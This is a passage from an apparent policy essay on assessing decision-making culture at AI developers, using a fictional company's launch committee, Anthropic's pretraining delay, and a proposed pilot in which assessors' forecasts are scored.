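| Competitor about to launch | Yes | No |
| Chief executive's share of speaking time | 45% | 22% |
| Objections raised | 3 | 6 |
| Objections answered with evidence | 1 | 5 |
| Changes made after an objection | 0 | 1 |

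The committee may have behaved well because the assessors were there, but it had also changed four of its seven quieter decisions before they arrived, so August was probably fairly typical of a quiet week. The recording, the messages, the past decisions and the safety testers' answers all fit the same explanation, which is that Marlow's leaders accept challenge until a competitor is about to launch, and then rely on their belief that delay only helps a less careful company instead of discussing the decision. No one had tried to estimate how many users Marlow would lose in a ten-day delay, or to find out whether the competitor's safeguards were worse.

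The team disagrees about the colour. One assessor wants red, because the pattern appeared in all five competitive launches and another is due in seven weeks. The member whose job is to argue for the company points out that there has been no serious incident, and that the model was well below Marlow's own threshold for severe harm from hacking. The team settles on orange, but adds that the rating will turn red if the next model reaches that threshold and the committee still decides the same way.

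Telling Marlow's founder to speak less would not deal with the belief, so the assessors ask the committee to write down, before the next launch date is public, which test results would delay the release and by how long. The chief executive may override this only by giving written reasons to the whole board. Testers will also present failures to the committee in person, alongside the agent's summary. After three more releases, the assessors will count again how many decisions changed after an objection. At least one of those releases needs to face a competing launch, because the committee already behaves well when there isn't one.

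### Which differences from banks are obstacles

Most of the differences between banks and AI developers affect how assessors should work. A few could prevent an assessment from having any effect.

| Difference | Effect on the assessment |
|---|---|
| Release cycles of weeks | Design: more decisions to compare, shorter validity |
| Trade secrets | Design: assessors work on the premises |
| Staff committed to a mission | Design: different interview questions |
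| Work done by AI agents | Design for now: test whether people understand the reports |
| Few companies | Makes examinations easier, but is an obstacle to testing the method |
| Control by founders | Obstacle to remedies |
| No capital add-on | Partial obstacle to remedies |
| No long-standing supervisor | Obstacle to access and follow-up |

AI agents are in the first group only while people make the final decisions. If leaders routinely approved whatever an agent recommended, assessors would learn little about why a launch went ahead from interviews about how the committee discussed it. They would also need technical tests of the agent.

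DNB can ask a bank's supervisory board to deal with a difficult chief executive, but at an AI developer, a founder with most of the votes may be able to replace the board. Assessors can still find out whether anyone contradicts the founder, and the founder may listen to their findings. If not, pressure has to come from outside the company, for instance from a regulator that can delay a release or a large customer that requires an assessment before it buys.

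A capital add-on has no direct counterpart at an AI developer. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) matches six mechanisms from Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, with equivalents for AI. The paper is mainly about models that developers use internally and risks that build up at several companies at once. It proposes "off-ramps" that companies commit to before a crisis. Its approach would complement an assessment like Marlow's, which could not detect whether five competitors were all relying on the same weak safeguard.

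At a single developer, the closest substitute for a capital add-on is probably a required delay before release. A regulator could require a company with poor challenge to wait an extra 14 days between its final tests and a release. The delay would set the company back against its competitors, which would give it a reason to improve, and testers could use the days to look for faults. But a delay, unlike capital, can't pay for damage after a release. Insurance might cover some ordinary harms, but it is very unlikely to cover a catastrophe.

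The most serious obstacle is that AI developers have no established supervisor. DNB's specialists rely on colleagues who have known the bank being assessed for years, and they can keep returning until it changes. Embedded evaluators could get to know a developer in a similar way, but the developer can stop inviting them. A voluntary scheme will therefore tend to reach the companies most willing to hear criticism.

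### Anthropic's delay as a key decision

In November 2026 Anthropic announced a decision that assessors could examine in this way. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, on the decision. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that they required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, which he called very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to other projects, including alignment.

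An outsider can't tell from these facts how Anthropic reached the decision. Staff may have argued about it for weeks, or a few leaders may have settled it in an afternoon. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already written in September that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. An assessor would want to know whether the discussion that followed could still have gone the other way. Other useful questions would be:

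- When did the company write down the higher standard, and who drafted it?
- Did anyone propose a delay of two weeks or six months, and why did the company choose six weeks?
- Would the hardware, data and code have been ready in November? If not, the delay cost less than it seems.
- Who argued against it, and what answer did they get?
- What has to be true in January for training to begin, and who can say that it isn't?

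The decision is a good one to study because it is recent, so people should remember the discussion, and because nobody knows yet how it will turn out, which limits hindsight bias. It also concerns the start of training, and outsiders see less of that than they do of a release. METR's team received its access before the announcement and may have notes from the time.

The main disadvantage of using this decision is that Anthropic chose to publicise it. Employees know the official explanation and may repeat it, and any company would rather discuss a decision that makes it look careful. The assessors should therefore also examine a decision that Anthropic did not announce, such as letting staff use a new model internally.

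The decision to restart may be even more informative. In December, assessors could ask several people separately what standard the company has to meet before restarting, and record their answers. In January, they could attend the meeting and see whether the company applies that standard, changes it or extends the delay. Any of these could be reasonable, so assessors would have to look at the arguments as well as the result.

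### The warning that culture is not a component

Kroll and colleagues would object if a developer treated an assessment like this as a safeguard. Drawing on research into disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, they warn that the elements of a safety culture are not "deployable artifacts with predictable risk-reduction effects". A company can't set up an anonymous reporting channel and expect a predictable reduction in accidents, as it might from fitting a second brake.

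One of their examples is the official dissenter, a person whose job is to criticise a plan. In experiments, groups with a devil's advocate changed little when the dissent was not authentic or the others saw it as a formality. Kroll and colleagues think such a critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and real influence over the decision. Engineers warned against launching Challenger in the cold, but their warnings did not stop the launch. Safety reports help when a team uses them to work through a problem, but they too can become a formality.

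This is a serious objection to lists of good practices, including the EU code's examples of a healthy risk culture, because a developer could adopt every item and go on making decisions as before. The objection is weaker against reconstructing real decisions, because assessors can see whether dissent had any effect. They would judge Marlow's new rule by whether it ever delays a release.

The warning also limits what a good rating can mean. A committee may argue openly, answer every objection and still be wrong about a system that nobody fully understands. Customers and regulators should not treat a green rating as evidence that a model is safe. One practical danger is that a developer could publish a green rating and use it to resist technical testing.

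Kroll and colleagues do recommend several cultural practices, such as the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and lists possible reasons. But much of their evidence comes from famous disasters, so it has the same hindsight problem as the bank cases. They argue that people should test whether documentation reduces risk instead of assuming it does, and the same applies to culture assessments.

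### A pilot that could fail

A pilot could test whether the assessments are consistent and whether they predict anything. Suppose six developers take part for 18 months, with money from a pooled fund that none of them controls. Two teams examine each developer separately. They have the same access, but each team chooses which key decisions to examine and whom to interview, and they don't share notes. Each team gives each developer a colour rating, then makes ten forecasts about it for the following 12 months.

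The forecasts have to be specific, such as a 40% chance that the company will release a model before finishing the tests its framework requires, or a 25% chance that it will weaken a published commitment. Both teams deposit their forecasts with an outside body before the developer sees any findings. A third group forecasts the same events using only public information, including the outside ratings of developers. If the assessors' forecasts are no more accurate than this group's, their months inside the companies didn't help them predict these events.

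The outside body can score each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. A 40% forecast scores 0.16 if the event doesn't happen and 0.36 if it does. The team with the lowest average score does best. This discourages teams from predicting trouble everywhere, because they would score badly at the companies that avoid it.

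Broken commitments are the best outcome to count, because a panel can check them against documents. The panel should list the commitments on the first day, so that a company can't improve its record by deleting some later. Incidents matter more but are harder to compare. An open company may report many small ones and a secretive company none, so the panel should separately count incidents that outsiders discovered. It should judge every outcome without knowing the ratings or forecasts.

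The organisers should announce in advance what would count as failure:

- The two teams choose the same colour for fewer than five of the six developers. If they picked colours at random, they would agree on five or more less than 2% of the time.
- The assessors' forecasts score no better than those of the group with public information.
- Developers rated red or orange break no more commitments than those rated green.

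The 2% figure assumes that all three colours are equally likely. If both teams rate nearly every company orange, their agreement means very little, and the organisers should treat that result as a failure too. The third test is weak with only six companies, and impossible if they all receive the same colour. The forecasts provide more evidence because each team makes 60 of them, though forecasts about the same company are likely to be right or wrong together.

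A team that finds an immediate danger must report it at once, even if this spoils a forecast. Companies may also spoil forecasts by improving after they receive their findings. The organisers could ask for two forecasts of each event, one assuming that the company makes the recommended changes and one assuming that it doesn't, and let the panel decide which applies. The pilot still couldn't establish that assessments make developers safer, because six companies are too few to compare a treated group with an untreated one.

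Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so twelve examinations at that price would cost at least $12 million. Their estimate includes extensive technical testing, so examining decisions alone should cost less. Either way, the total is small compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend.

If the teams disagree with each other, developers and regulators should stop using the colours. If the teams agree but their colours don't predict the outcomes the assessors chose, the assessors may be describing a real habit that has little to do with those outcomes. In that case a board could still use the plainer facts, such as how many objections reached the committee and how many changed a decision, but no one should present these facts as a measure of risk.
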